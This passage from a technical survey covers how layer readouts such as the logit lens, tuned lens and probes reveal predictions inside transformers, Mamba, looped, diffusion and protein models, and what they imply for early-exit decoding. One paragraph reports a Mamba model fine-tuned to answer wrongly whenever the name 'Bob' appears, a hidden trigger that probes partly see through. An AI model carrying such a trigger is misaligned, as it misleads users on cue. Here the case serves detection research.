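| Two-tower, state | 4.81–5.06 | 2.93 |
| Two-tower, prediction | 3.52 | 4.35 |
| Sequential, state | 4.81–5.06 | 2.03 |
| Sequential, prediction | 3.51 | 4.45 |

(Kim gives the next-token loss of the separate state towers as a single range.)

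A loss of 5.24 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 190, and a loss of 3.5 to about 33. Even the top layer of a state tower reveals little more about the next token than the current token does by itself. The tower reads text from left to right and was trained only to predict the next token, so these two conditions are not enough to produce the early predictions found in GPT-2. The residual stream at each position must also lead to an output at that position, as it does in GPT-2 but not in a state tower. Voita and colleagues' comparison of a translation encoder with a language model suggested the same conclusion, but their encoder could also see the whole sentence.

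The probes measure what information can be recovered from the states, but Kim did not test whether the states are aligned with the unembedding. Apart from normalization, the logit lens is also a linear readout, so it should not do better than a trained linear probe, though a more flexible probe might. Kim notes that even at the top of the prediction tower, the linear probes do worse than the model's own output, so they miss some of the information there.

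The ordinary transformer keeps information about the previous token through most of its layers, then loses it abruptly. The probe's loss rises from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. This is likely because no later position reads the top layer's output, so the model can discard stored context there without harm. The prediction towers, which don't have to store anything for later positions, lose this information gradually, starting around layer 4 or 5.

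Kim also tested whether the models use the stored token. In the "Nora Vance" example, an attention head in the state tower would record "Nora" at the position of "Vance", and a head in the prediction tower would later search for that record. Kim removed the three heads in the state tower that attended most strongly to the previous token. On tokens that the model could copy from earlier text in this way, the loss rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 after removing heads that attended little to the previous token. In Sequential with 12 layers per tower, the damage was clearly specific to copying, but this was less consistent in the other models.

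### Reading a finished state

When Kim restricted which state layers a trained Two-tower model could read, cutting off the later layers hurt the model more than cutting off the earlier ones. This suggested giving every prediction layer access to the top state layer, as Sequential does. The table compares versions with six layers per tower to a 12-layer transformer. All have about 92 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices, and need about the same arithmetic per token, except the last version, which has slightly fewer parameters and needs slightly less arithmetic.

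| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.865 |
| Two-tower | 2.838 |
| Sequential | 2.801 |
| Sequential, prediction continues the state's stream | 2.826 |
| Sequential, all prediction layers share one set of keys and values | 2.816 |
| Sequential with both changes | 2.850 |

Reading the finished state also makes the lower prediction layers more informative. With 12 layers per tower, the next-token probe's loss falls to 5.0 nats at prediction layer 2 in Sequential and layer 6 in Two-tower, and to 4.5 nats at layer 5 in Sequential and layer 8 in Two-tower. By the top layer, the two models' losses are almost equal. This supports the earlier suggestion that a finished encoding helps a T5 decoder to predict early. However, Sequential's predictions do not form any sooner when layers are counted from the input, because its second prediction layer comes after 12 state layers.

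Continuing the state's stream instead of starting a fresh one raises the loss by 0.025 nats, or about 2.5% in perplexity. In that version, later positions read only the top state layer, so the prediction layers don't have to store anything, but they start from a vector that already stores context. Competing gradients could explain this increase. If they were the main cause, blocking the gradient that flows back through the starting vector should have lowered the loss, but it raised the loss further, to 2.846. The inherited contents may themselves raise the loss, because the prediction layers would have to cancel them. Blocking the gradient also prevents the state tower from preparing a better starting vector, so the test doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both results come from a single run. Replacing the fresh stream's own embedding with one learned placeholder changed the loss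 only slightly, to 2.805.

### How controlled the comparison is

Unlike Llama 2 and the small translation model in the previous section, Two-tower and Sequential differ only in which state layer the prediction tower reads. Kim trained both from scratch on the same 20 billion tokens, with the same number of parameters and learning-rate schedule, and ran the main versions twice. Sequential's lead of 0.037 nats over Two-tower is therefore good evidence about that design choice. The comparison with the ordinary transformer involves more differences, including the effective depth and the number of embedding tables.

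The models are small. Kim trained both designs at sizes up to 327 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary matrices. The probe results held at that size, with next-token losses of 5.13 and 4.94 at the top of the state tower in two runs. But Sequential's lead over the ordinary transformer narrowed from 0.079 nats at 27 million parameters to 0.042 at 327 million. Kim attributes this partly to dividing the layers between two towers and to reading only one state layer, so the narrowing may not mean that wider hidden states resolve the conflict. Still, these results can't show how much the conflict matters in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

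After further training on long texts, Sequential was also worse at retrieving a five-digit number hidden in 32,000 tokens of filler, succeeding in 15% of trials compared with 28% for the ordinary transformer. Kim trained all the models on one collection of web text and did not tune the learning rate for each design.

### Do ordinary models already divide the work?

An ordinary decoder-only model might process the context in its lower layers and predict in its upper layers, in effect using them as an encoder and a decoder. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would be the best strategy. They generated artificial languages from a grammar in which each symbol expands into two lower-level symbols, producing a sentence of 16 tokens after four levels.

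The best possible next-token predictor for such a language is an algorithm called belief propagation, which runs in two passes. The upward pass uses the tokens seen so far to work out which symbol probably produced the latest pair of tokens, then which symbol produced the group of four, and so on up the tree. The downward pass starts near the top and estimates which symbol will produce the next large group of tokens, then the next smaller group within it, and finally the next token. With L levels, this takes 2L − 1 steps, or seven for these languages.

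If each layer performed one step, the lower half of the network would contain beliefs only about the text so far. The first layers of the upper half would contain beliefs about the kind of phrase to come, and only the top layer would contain token probabilities. A logit lens should then reveal little about the next token below the top layer. A trained lens could do better by translating a belief about the next phrase into a rough guess at its first token, as the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5 translated early evidence into an answer.

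Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of these languages that shared the upper levels of the grammar but not the lower ones. Linear maps could predict the beliefs at each step of the algorithm from layers at roughly the expected depth. The match was better when the theory assumed that beliefs fade gradually after use, which is plausible in a residual stream, rather than vanish at once. Hidden states for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, where the theory places the shared levels of the grammar.

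However, some of the transformers learned a shortcut. When every sentence has the same tree shape, a model can complete the upward pass and then combine all the results into a prediction in one final layer. The transformers tended to learn this shortcut when the training text rarely or never mixed the two languages. With trees of varying shape, which are closer to natural sentences, the similarity between translations again peaked in the middle, as expected from the two-pass algorithm.

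The evidence from pretrained models is less direct. In OLMo-3-7B, the similarity between English sentences and their Polish translations also peaks in the middle layers, which is consistent with Wendler and colleagues' finding of English words in Llama 2. But a middle layer can represent meaning in a form shared between languages and also contain a next-token prediction. In GPT-2, the token the model finally predicts is usually among the leading candidates in the readouts by the middle of the network, which is evidence against a strict division between layers that represent meaning and layers that predict.

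### Drafting with the last two layers

*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) uses the division between context and prediction for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them all in one pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from its own prediction. Early-exit methods draft with the lower layers, whereas SEED drafts with only the last two of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba.

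To draft a token, SEED feeds the latest token's embedding directly into layer 27. Layers 27 and 28 then attend to keys and values that the full model computed for the checked text during its last pass. The prediction starts from a shallow vector but uses context that has passed through at least 26 layers, as in Kim's Sequential model.

When both methods drafted four tokens at a time on school mathematics problems, the full model accepted 73.0% of SEED's tokens and 43.1% of those from LayerSkip, an early-exit method that drafted with the first eight layers. Across four tasks, SEED made generation 2.6 times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, and 2.7 times as fast with the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. With SEED, the smaller model answered 57.1% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

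These results show that two layers can do most of the computation needed to predict the next few tokens, given deeply processed context. They are weak evidence that the original Qwen3 model already works this way, because Lin and colleagues call the division "purely conceptual" and fine-tuned the whole model to draft from plain embeddings. The training changed the hidden states most around layer 26, where they had placed the boundary. But it left the early and middle layers very similar to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so most of the context processing that SEED relies on was probably there already. Linear probes also predicted tokens several positions ahead more accurately from SEED's layer 26 than from the same layer after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that training on the drafting task made the lower layers store more about upcoming text.

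Kim's probes give the most direct evidence on whether an ordinary transformer separates storing context from predicting, though the model they test is small. It keeps the previous token available until close to the top, so it is still storing context at depths where predictions are already readable in GPT-2. Storage and prediction seem to overlap for most of the depth, with storage ending only in the last layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, too, the imminent output dominates the Jacobian lens's readout only close to the top.

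### Widening or replacing the residual stream

Some newer transformers have several residual streams at each position without assigning them separate jobs. With hyper-connections, a layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes one output v and adds a different multiple of v to each stream. The streams also mix with one another between layers:

x(s) after the layer = Σ A(s, r) x(r) + q(s) v

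where the sum runs over all streams r, A contains the mixing weights and q(s) is the multiple for stream s. In a common variant, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, every row and column of A adds up to 1. Mixing then moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged, so the total grows by (Σ q(s)) v at each layer. If the model adds up its streams before the unembedding, the logit lens still gives a subtotal of the final logits, apart from normalization, provided the researcher applies it to the total.

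Reading only one stream may be misleading. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams and removed two at a time. Restoring stream 0 alone undid 84% of the damage from removing streams 0 and 1, while restoring stream 1 alone undid 59%. Streams that looked similar could differ in how much the model relied on them. Peng and colleagues warn that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

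Streams trained for different objectives can stay similar through most of a network. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained some streams of a document-search model to match words and others to match meanings, and the streams diverged only in the final layers. The model does not predict next tokens, and it started from a pretrained encoder whose streams were identical copies, which may have helped keep them similar.

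*Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, a design from the Kimi Team in which each layer receives a weighted average of the token's embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, instead of their running sum. The weights come from a softmax and differ from layer to layer, so one layer can largely ignore an output that the next layer weights heavily. An ordinary transformer has one hidden state after layer 20, which all later layers build on. With attention residuals, layers 21 and 30 combine the outputs of the first 20 layers in different proportions, so a readout "after layer 20" depends on which layer's weights the researcher uses.

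## State-space, looped and masked diffusion models

A layer readout needs a running sum that leads to the unembedding, but the contributions to that sum don't have to come from attention. Mamba and RWKV are language models that process text from left to right without it. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text. A Mamba or RWKV layer instead keeps a recurrent state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

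s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input at position t, s(t) the recurrent state and y(t) the result that the layer adds to the residual stream. In Mamba, which belongs to a class called state-space models, these parameters vary with the input, so a layer can retain some tokens and forget others.

A lens reads the hidden state, which carries information from one layer to the next at a single position, as in a transformer. The recurrent state is separate and carries information from one position to the next within a layer.

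### Lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. These models and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, so differences in training data should not affect the comparison. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in Pythia. The result supports the view that early readouts depend on the residual stream and the next-token target, not on attention.

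Mamba differs in its lowest layers, where the lenses show the input token. With the logit lens, Mamba's perplexity was similar to RWKV's in the later layers but much higher in the early ones. With the tuned lens, it was higher than both RWKV's and Pythia's at the same relative depth, for all sizes tested. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings, since the RWKV and Pythia models have separate input and output embedding matrices. They did not test this by training a Mamba model with separate matrices.

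### Tied matrices and GPT-2

GPT-2 and several other models also have tied embeddings, but their early readouts differ.

| Model | Matrices | Readouts from early layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Tied | Input token almost never first after layer 1 |
| BLOOM, OPT 125M | Tied | Input token often first in more than half of the layers |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Tied | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 |
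| Mamba | Tied | Input token in the earliest layers |
| Pythia, RWKV-v4 | Separate | Lower perplexity than Mamba's with the tuned lens |

Tying therefore isn't enough to produce the repetition. It ensures that the starting vector decodes to the input token, but the layers determine how long that remains true. Suppose the toy model has tied embeddings and the current token is "Paris", so the residual stream starts at (2, 0) and gives "Paris" a logit of 4, "Rome" 0 and "the" 2. If the first layer adds (−1.5, 1.5), the logits become 1, 3 and 2, and "Rome" ranks first. If it adds only (−0.5, 0.5), they become 3, 1 and 2, and the readout still repeats "Paris". GPT-2's first layer apparently makes the larger kind of change.

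Mamba's slower change may be due to its smaller layers. Each Mamba layer is a single block that replaces both attention and the feed-forward network, and a Mamba model has about twice as many layers as a transformer of the same size. So its first layer may correspond to only half of GPT-2's first layer.

Tying also can't fully explain why the repetition remains in the tuned lens. The logit lens must use the same matrix that produced the embedding, but the tuned lens's translator can apply any other matrix first, so it could turn the embedding of "Barack" into a prediction of "Obama".

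There is some evidence that tying makes early layers harder to read even with a translator. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the tuned lens's KL divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The gap persisted through the early layers, then gradually narrowed.

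Their explanation is that a tied matrix mainly learns to serve as the unembedding. Early in training, it receives much larger gradients from the output step than from its use as the embedding. After the best linear alignment, token vectors in the tied OLMo matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding. Increasing the input-side gradients during training reduced this bias, which is causal evidence for the explanation. A tied model therefore starts with a vector better suited to predicting the current token than to representing it for the layers above.

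The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying may not explain the whole gap. The lenses may also have been far from fully trained. In Kim's experiments, a bigram model's loss was only about 3.4 bits above that of a 12-layer transformer. If OLMo is similar, a good translator at the input layer should be much less than 7 bits from the final output. Part of the gap could then reflect a difference in how quickly the two sets of translators learned.

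### Information outside the hidden state

A lens on Mamba or RWKV does not read the recurrent state, though this state affects the output. Paulo and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5. They took the difference between the recurrent states produced by an instruction to use French and an instruction to write in English, then added half of it to the model's state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. A lens can show information from the state only after a layer has used it to update the residual stream. The same is true of the keys and values stored in a transformer.

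They also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct ones when "Alice" did. Linear probes trained on easy "Alice" questions could still partly recover the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions from the states that led to wrong outputs. One type of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on a transformer trained on the same data, where 0.5 is chance. A tuned lens would probably show the wrong answer, because it is trained to match the model's output.

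### Huginn and the coda lens

A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without more weights. In principle, such a model could work through the intermediate steps of a problem in its hidden states instead of writing them out. Researchers call this latent chain of thought, and layer readouts are an obvious way to look for it.

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight blocks, each an ordinary transformer layer. The first two blocks, the prelude, process the input. The next four, the recurrent blocks R1 to R4, run repeatedly, and the last two, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. The recurrent part starts from random noise, and R1 receives the prelude's output at the start of every pass. With 16 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

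In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the logit lens is compared with a method called the coda lens, which runs the intermediate state through the coda before the unembedding:

p = softmax(W_U norm(C(norm(h))))

where C stands for the two coda blocks. Like DecoderLens, it uses the model's own later layers to interpret an earlier state.

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They read the state at the last position, just before the model answers. The table describes the top five tokens after the first few passes.

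| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Many numbers | Words such as "answer" and "clarification" |
| R2 | Many numbers | Words such as "answer" and "greeting" |
| R3 | Many numbers | Numbers mixed with words such as "Answer" |
| R4 | Unrelated words | Nearly all numbers |

After the last pass, the logit lens decoded one R4 state as "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. The average rank of the model's final answer rose and fell with each pass through the loop, in opposite directions for the two lenses. At every block, one of the two lenses could decode numbers, so the model had not lost the answer and then recovered it. The numbers are recoverable from R4's output but not aligned with the unembedding.

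This kind of repetition is to be expected in a looped model. Each block has the same weights in every pass, so R1 works best if its input has roughly the same format each time. The format can change between R1 and R4, but it has to change back before the next pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs from the other blocks because its output must suit both R1 and the coda. The coda can read R4's output after different numbers of passes because Huginn's developers varied that number during training. The coda was not trained to read the output of R1 or R2, so its failure there is weak evidence about what those states contain.

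### The search for hidden steps

To look for latent reasoning, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should rise in the ranking before the answer. But both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples their order reversed around the sixth pass, and the paper doesn't explain why.

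This is weak evidence against hidden steps. A model could compute 6 at an earlier position, such as the "3", and pass the result on through attention without ever ranking 6 first at the last position. The example problems in the prompt also had single-digit answers, which would make every digit likely. Using a digit unrelated to the problem as the baseline, instead of the word "the", could correct for that. Lu and colleagues ran no interventions, and they acknowledge that their lenses may have missed subtler reasoning.

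Extra passes through the loop don't replace written reasoning in Huginn on a harder task, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When it had to answer immediately, Huginn solved 3.11% of them with 4 passes and 4.93% with 32, and up to 256 passes brought no further improvement. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 24.87% under strict grading and 38.13% under more lenient grading.

Huginn's results don't carry over to every looped model. Ouro runs its entire stack of 24 layers four times, with no prelude or coda. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Ouro's developers trained it to predict at intermediate depths, so an earlier state needs only the final normalization and the unembedding to give a prediction. Its early predictions are aligned by design, like those of the T5 decoders in CALM. Still, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language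 models* (2026) reports that a Jacobian lens fitted to Ouro's unrolled loop breaks down at the boundaries between passes.

### Readable steps and usable steps

Small models trained on artificial tasks allow a better test, because the researcher knows every correct intermediate step. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, September 2026) studied two looped transformers with three layers and a width of 256. In the main task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, much like asking in which city the employer of someone's mother is based. Training used up to 11 relations and rewarded only the final answer.

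The first model, MR-Loop, receives the input embeddings again in each pass and gives its answer at a marker after the last relation. After each pass, the logit lens at this marker ranked the correct intermediate entity first in every case tested, even in problems with 14 relations. To test whether the model used this entity, Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with one from another problem. The model then applied the next relation from the original problem to the transplanted entity in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth. The hidden steps in this model are aligned and used, so a looped transformer can learn step-by-step reasoning that the logit lens can follow.

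DR-Loop, the other model, receives the embeddings only once and keeps each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it. An entity can remain readable there after it has stopped being useful. After additional passes, the logit lens still identified the second entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698. The direction seems to mark whether the state is ready for the next step, which the entity readout does not show.

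Both models could also reach the right answer without readable steps. In another task, the model multiplies a running number by the next number in the list, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, running numbers of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model can get the right answer without distinguishing them. On this task, MR-Loop solved problems longer than those in training, although the logit lens could barely detect the early intermediate values. In a version of the task where every such difference affected the answer, the successful MR-Loop models showed much more complete sequences of steps.

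These results may not carry over to Huginn, since the small models had a single narrow task. But they show that a model can compute correctly even when its intermediate results don't appear in a readout, and that a result that does appear may no longer be used in the computation.

### What a readout means in a masked diffusion model

A masked diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masks and fills them in over many steps, using context on both sides. At each step, the model predicts all the masked tokens at once. A selection rule keeps some of the predictions, and the other tokens remain masked for the next step. Researchers have studied intermediate-layer predictions most closely in LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, and Dream, which has 7 billion.

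In a left-to-right model, the input at each position already contains that position's token, so the model predicts the next one. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA is trained to predict the hidden token at each masked position, where the input contains only the mask. Its layers turn the mask's embedding into that prediction, so a readout from layer 15 at a masked position is an early guess at the token in that same position, as in BERT.

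Dream is an exception because its developers started from a left-to-right model and kept that model's offset, so the state at one position predicts the token at the next. A researcher who read Dream the same way as LLaDA would compare each prediction with the wrong token.

Each position can also have more than one prediction trajectory. If a token stays masked for 20 steps, the model runs all its layers 20 times and produces 20 sequences of readouts, each based on more of the surrounding text than the last. A prediction can stop changing between layers in one step and still change in a later step.

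### LLaDA, layer by layer

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaDA while it answered ten GSM8K problems in 64 steps each. They counted a readout as correct if its top token matched LLaDA's final output, whether or not that output solved the problem.

The early layers predicted few tokens correctly. Accuracy rose with depth at both masked and visible positions, most clearly in the last few of the 32 layers. It was higher at visible positions because the answer is part of the input. With tied embeddings, repeating the input token would give the right answer there, whereas in Mamba it counts as a failure. The gains at masked positions are more informative, since the model has to infer those tokens from context. In the later layers, wrong predictions became correct more often than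 correct ones became wrong.

The hidden states changed gradually. States in neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.930, with the largest change at the first layer. The prediction can still change suddenly, because a small change in the state can reverse the order of two tokens with similar logits. Using the logit lens, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that predictions settled gradually in two diffusion models with 124 million parameters but changed abruptly at particular layers in two large models, LLaDA and Dream.

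Zhong and colleagues also removed layers to see which ones LLaDA needs. The complete model solved seven of the ten problems. It solved one without layers 29 to 32, three without layers 15 to 18, and none without layers 1 to 4. Removing a single layer reduced accuracy from 70% to 60.9% on average. These figures are rough because there were only ten problems, but like the readouts, they indicate that the last layers still do essential computation.

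### Settling late and making mistakes

Predictions that settle late are more often wrong. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, masked the digits of the final answer and some earlier digits in 2,000 worked arithmetic problems. For each digit of the answer, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, ranked the final prediction first. They also measured how far that prediction's probability had fallen from its peak in those layers.

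The table gives error rates for Dream, which has 28 layers, when the final probability was between 0.6 and 0.9. A small drop here is 0.08 to 0.16, and a large drop is 0.32 to 0.40.

| Final layers that agree | Errors after a small drop | Errors after a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| 5–8 | 4.6% | 23.7% |
| 9 or more | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The number of agreeing layers helps indicate whether a prediction is correct, beyond what the final probability shows. Among predictions with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the error rate was 26.5% when at least two layers agreed and 4.6% when at least ten did. Above 0.95, the number of agreeing layers made almost no difference because nearly all predictions were correct.

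He, Liu and colleagues used these measurements to decide which predictions to keep at each step. Their method reduces the number of steps but still runs every layer. With it, LLaDA needed an average of 72 model runs per GSM8K problem instead of 256, and its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 76.5% for the standard procedure. When they relied on agreement between layers without considering the drop in probability, LLaDA's score on a set of programming problems fell from 43.3% to 31.1%. Taking the drop into account raised it to 41.5%.

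A prediction that is stable across layers can still be premature. In one example, the model settled on a final answer of $1,330 before it had filled in the calculation; delaying the answer gave the correct $1,430. In the masking experiment, He, Liu and colleagues compared different patterns of missing digits for the same problem. The answer was wrong 17 to 30 percentage points more often when the model was more uncertain about the earlier missing digits. Their method therefore also delays a prediction when the model is too uncertain about the masked positions before it.

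Some properties of a text form at much earlier steps than others. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to follow topic and sentiment features from step to step. In MDLM, one of the small models, topic features reached half their total growth within the first 2% of the steps, and sentiment features only after 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, which the paper attributes to Dream having started as a left-to-right model. Reading the layers at a single step can't show this development.

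### Protein models with three training objectives

Protein models, which treat each amino acid as a token, make it possible to compare left-to-right, masked and diffusion training with a single tool. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to 26 protein models from seven families. ProGen2 and ProGen3 predict the next amino acid; ESM2, ESM3 and Profluent-E1 fill in masked ones; and DPLM and DPLM2 are diffusion models. For the masked and diffusion models, the researchers read predictions only at masked positions.

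In every family, the KL divergence from the final output fell toward the later layers. The top prediction often matched the final one quite early and then changed little, while the probabilities kept shifting. In ESM2, agreement started lower and rose toward the end, with the largest gains in the final layers of the larger versions. The training objective determines which token a readout refers to, but the readouts approach the final output in all three cases.

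The early agreement is less impressive than it would be in a language model. There are only about 20 amino acids, and some are much more common than others, so a translator that had learned only these frequencies would often match the final prediction.

A test against laboratory data avoids this problem. Siji and colleagues used each layer's readout, without a trained translator, to predict the effects of mutations measured in 217 sets of experiments. In most of the larger models, accuracy improved up to the middle or later layers and then leveled off. ESM3, which also learned from protein structures, improved little until after the first 60% of its layers. In those first layers, its states for a protein's sequence were very similar to its states for the protein's structure, so the model may use these layers to convert the two kinds of input into a common format.

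Siji and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time at some positions and measured the effect on other positions. In the left-to-right models, skipping late layers had little effect. In the masked and diffusion models, skipping layers in an early region also had little effect. The families also differ in training data, size and architecture, and they compare models only within a family, so the experiment can't show that the training objective alone caused this difference.

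## Early exit in open models from Llama 2 to Qwen3

Shan and colleagues found that Llama 2's unembedding first gives the top rank to the model's eventual output token after about two thirds of the layers, on average. In principle, an early-exit rule could skip a good part of that model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its successors were trained on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, compared with 2 trillion), so they may use their layers more fully and leave less to skip. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models released between 2023 and 2025 in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*.

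### The early-exit adaptability score

Exiting at layer ℓ of an L-layer model skips a share w(ℓ) = (L − ℓ)/L of the layers. To estimate how much the exit would change the output, Wei and colleagues apply the logit lens at layer ℓ and compute the cosine similarity between its logits and the final ones. They rescale this similarity linearly so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives S(ℓ), and combine the two numbers in a weighted geometric mean:

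A(ℓ) = S(ℓ)^α · w(ℓ)^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts relative to skipping. Suppose α is 0.5 and the logits at layer 16 of 32 have a cosine similarity of 0.28 to the final ones. Rescaling turns 0.28 into 0.64, so A(16) is √(0.64 × 0.5), or about 0.57. The early-exit adaptability score is the average of A(ℓ) over all layers below the top.

The score's practical range is narrower than 0 to 1. With equal weights, a model whose every layer produced the final logits would score about 0.67, because exiting near the top skips few layers. A model whose intermediate logits all had a cosine similarity of zero to the final ones would score about 0.47, because rescaling turns zero into 0.5.

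The similarity measurements used 100 prompts from each of four datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The curves for Qwen3-8B looked alike on all four, and Wei and colleagues conclude that early-exit behavior depends mainly on the model and only weakly on the task.

### Layers skipped with an oracle

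Like Schuster and colleagues, Wei and colleagues tested an oracle. Their oracle compares each layer's logits with the final layer's and outputs the top token from the lowest layer whose similarity reaches a threshold. The whole model runs for each token, so missing keys and values don't affect the results.

For each model and dataset, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

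| Model | Score | MMLU: layers skipped | MMLU: accuracy | GSM8K: layers skipped | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 41% → 38% | 2.13% | 21% → 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 54% → 52% | 0.04% | 37% → 33% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 76% → 73% | 0.18% | 85% → 82% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0% | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 41% → 39% | 0.62% | 54% → 51% |
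| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 74% → 69% | 4.48% | 61% → 57% |

Even the best result, about 7% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, would save little time. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, 0.18% amounts to skipping one layer about every 17 tokens.

With 100 prompts per dataset, the permitted loss is five questions, so a few borderline answers could change the chosen threshold. Qwen2-7B's 24% accuracy on MMLU is also suspicious, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The score may reflect a problem with the prompts or with how the benchmark extracted answers.

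The score matches the oracle results only loosely. Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B have almost the same score, but the share of layers the oracle skipped on MMLU was 47 times as large for Llama 2 as for Qwen3.

The oracle in Wei and colleagues' study is an upper bound only for exit rules based on the similarity of logits, though they treat it as an upper bound on early exit in general. An oracle that exits at the first layer with the right top token can skip more layers without changing the output. Shan and colleagues measured this kind of oracle in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and their averages correspond to skipping 27% to 35% of the layers. The two studies used different tasks and versions of the model, but a gap this large suggests that the similarity threshold ruled out many layers that already ranked the right token first.

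### Similar logits, different tokens

The toy model shows how cosine similarity can mislead. One layer below the top, its logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" were (1, 2, 1.5), and its final logits were (4, 1, 2.5). Adding the same number to all three logits in either set changes the cosine similarity between the sets but not the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

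| Adjustment | Earlier logits | Final logits | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 1.5) | (4, 1, 2.5) | 0.75 |
| Add 10 to each | (11, 12, 11.5) | (14, 11, 12.5) | 0.99 |
| Subtract the mean | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | −1 |

In every row, the earlier layer predicts "Rome" and the final layer predicts "Paris", with the same probabilities as before. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most are irrelevant at any given position. The logits of these irrelevant tokens can dominate the similarity, so differences in score between models may partly reflect the general level of each model's logits.

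GPT-OSS-20B may be such a case. Its logits at every layer were similar to the final ones, but the overlap between each layer's top ten tokens and the final top ten fluctuated much more. Wei and colleagues interpret this as early calibration followed by small changes among tokens with similar scores. But if the model outputs its top-ranked token, those small changes determine which token that is.

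Other similarity measures lead to much later exits. When Wei and colleagues based the oracle for Qwen3-8B on hidden states or on the top ten tokens, accuracy held up at every threshold, but few layers could be skipped. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) required a cosine similarity of 0.98 between a token's hidden state and its final one. Nearly all tokens reached this only at layer 31 of 32 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and layer 35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The system still runs every layer during generation, so no keys or values are missing.

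All these tests use the plain logit lens or compare states directly, so they measure whether predictions are *aligned*, not whether they are *recoverable*. A decline from one generation to the next could mean that newer models form their predictions later, or only that they convert them into the output format later.

### Generations and architectures

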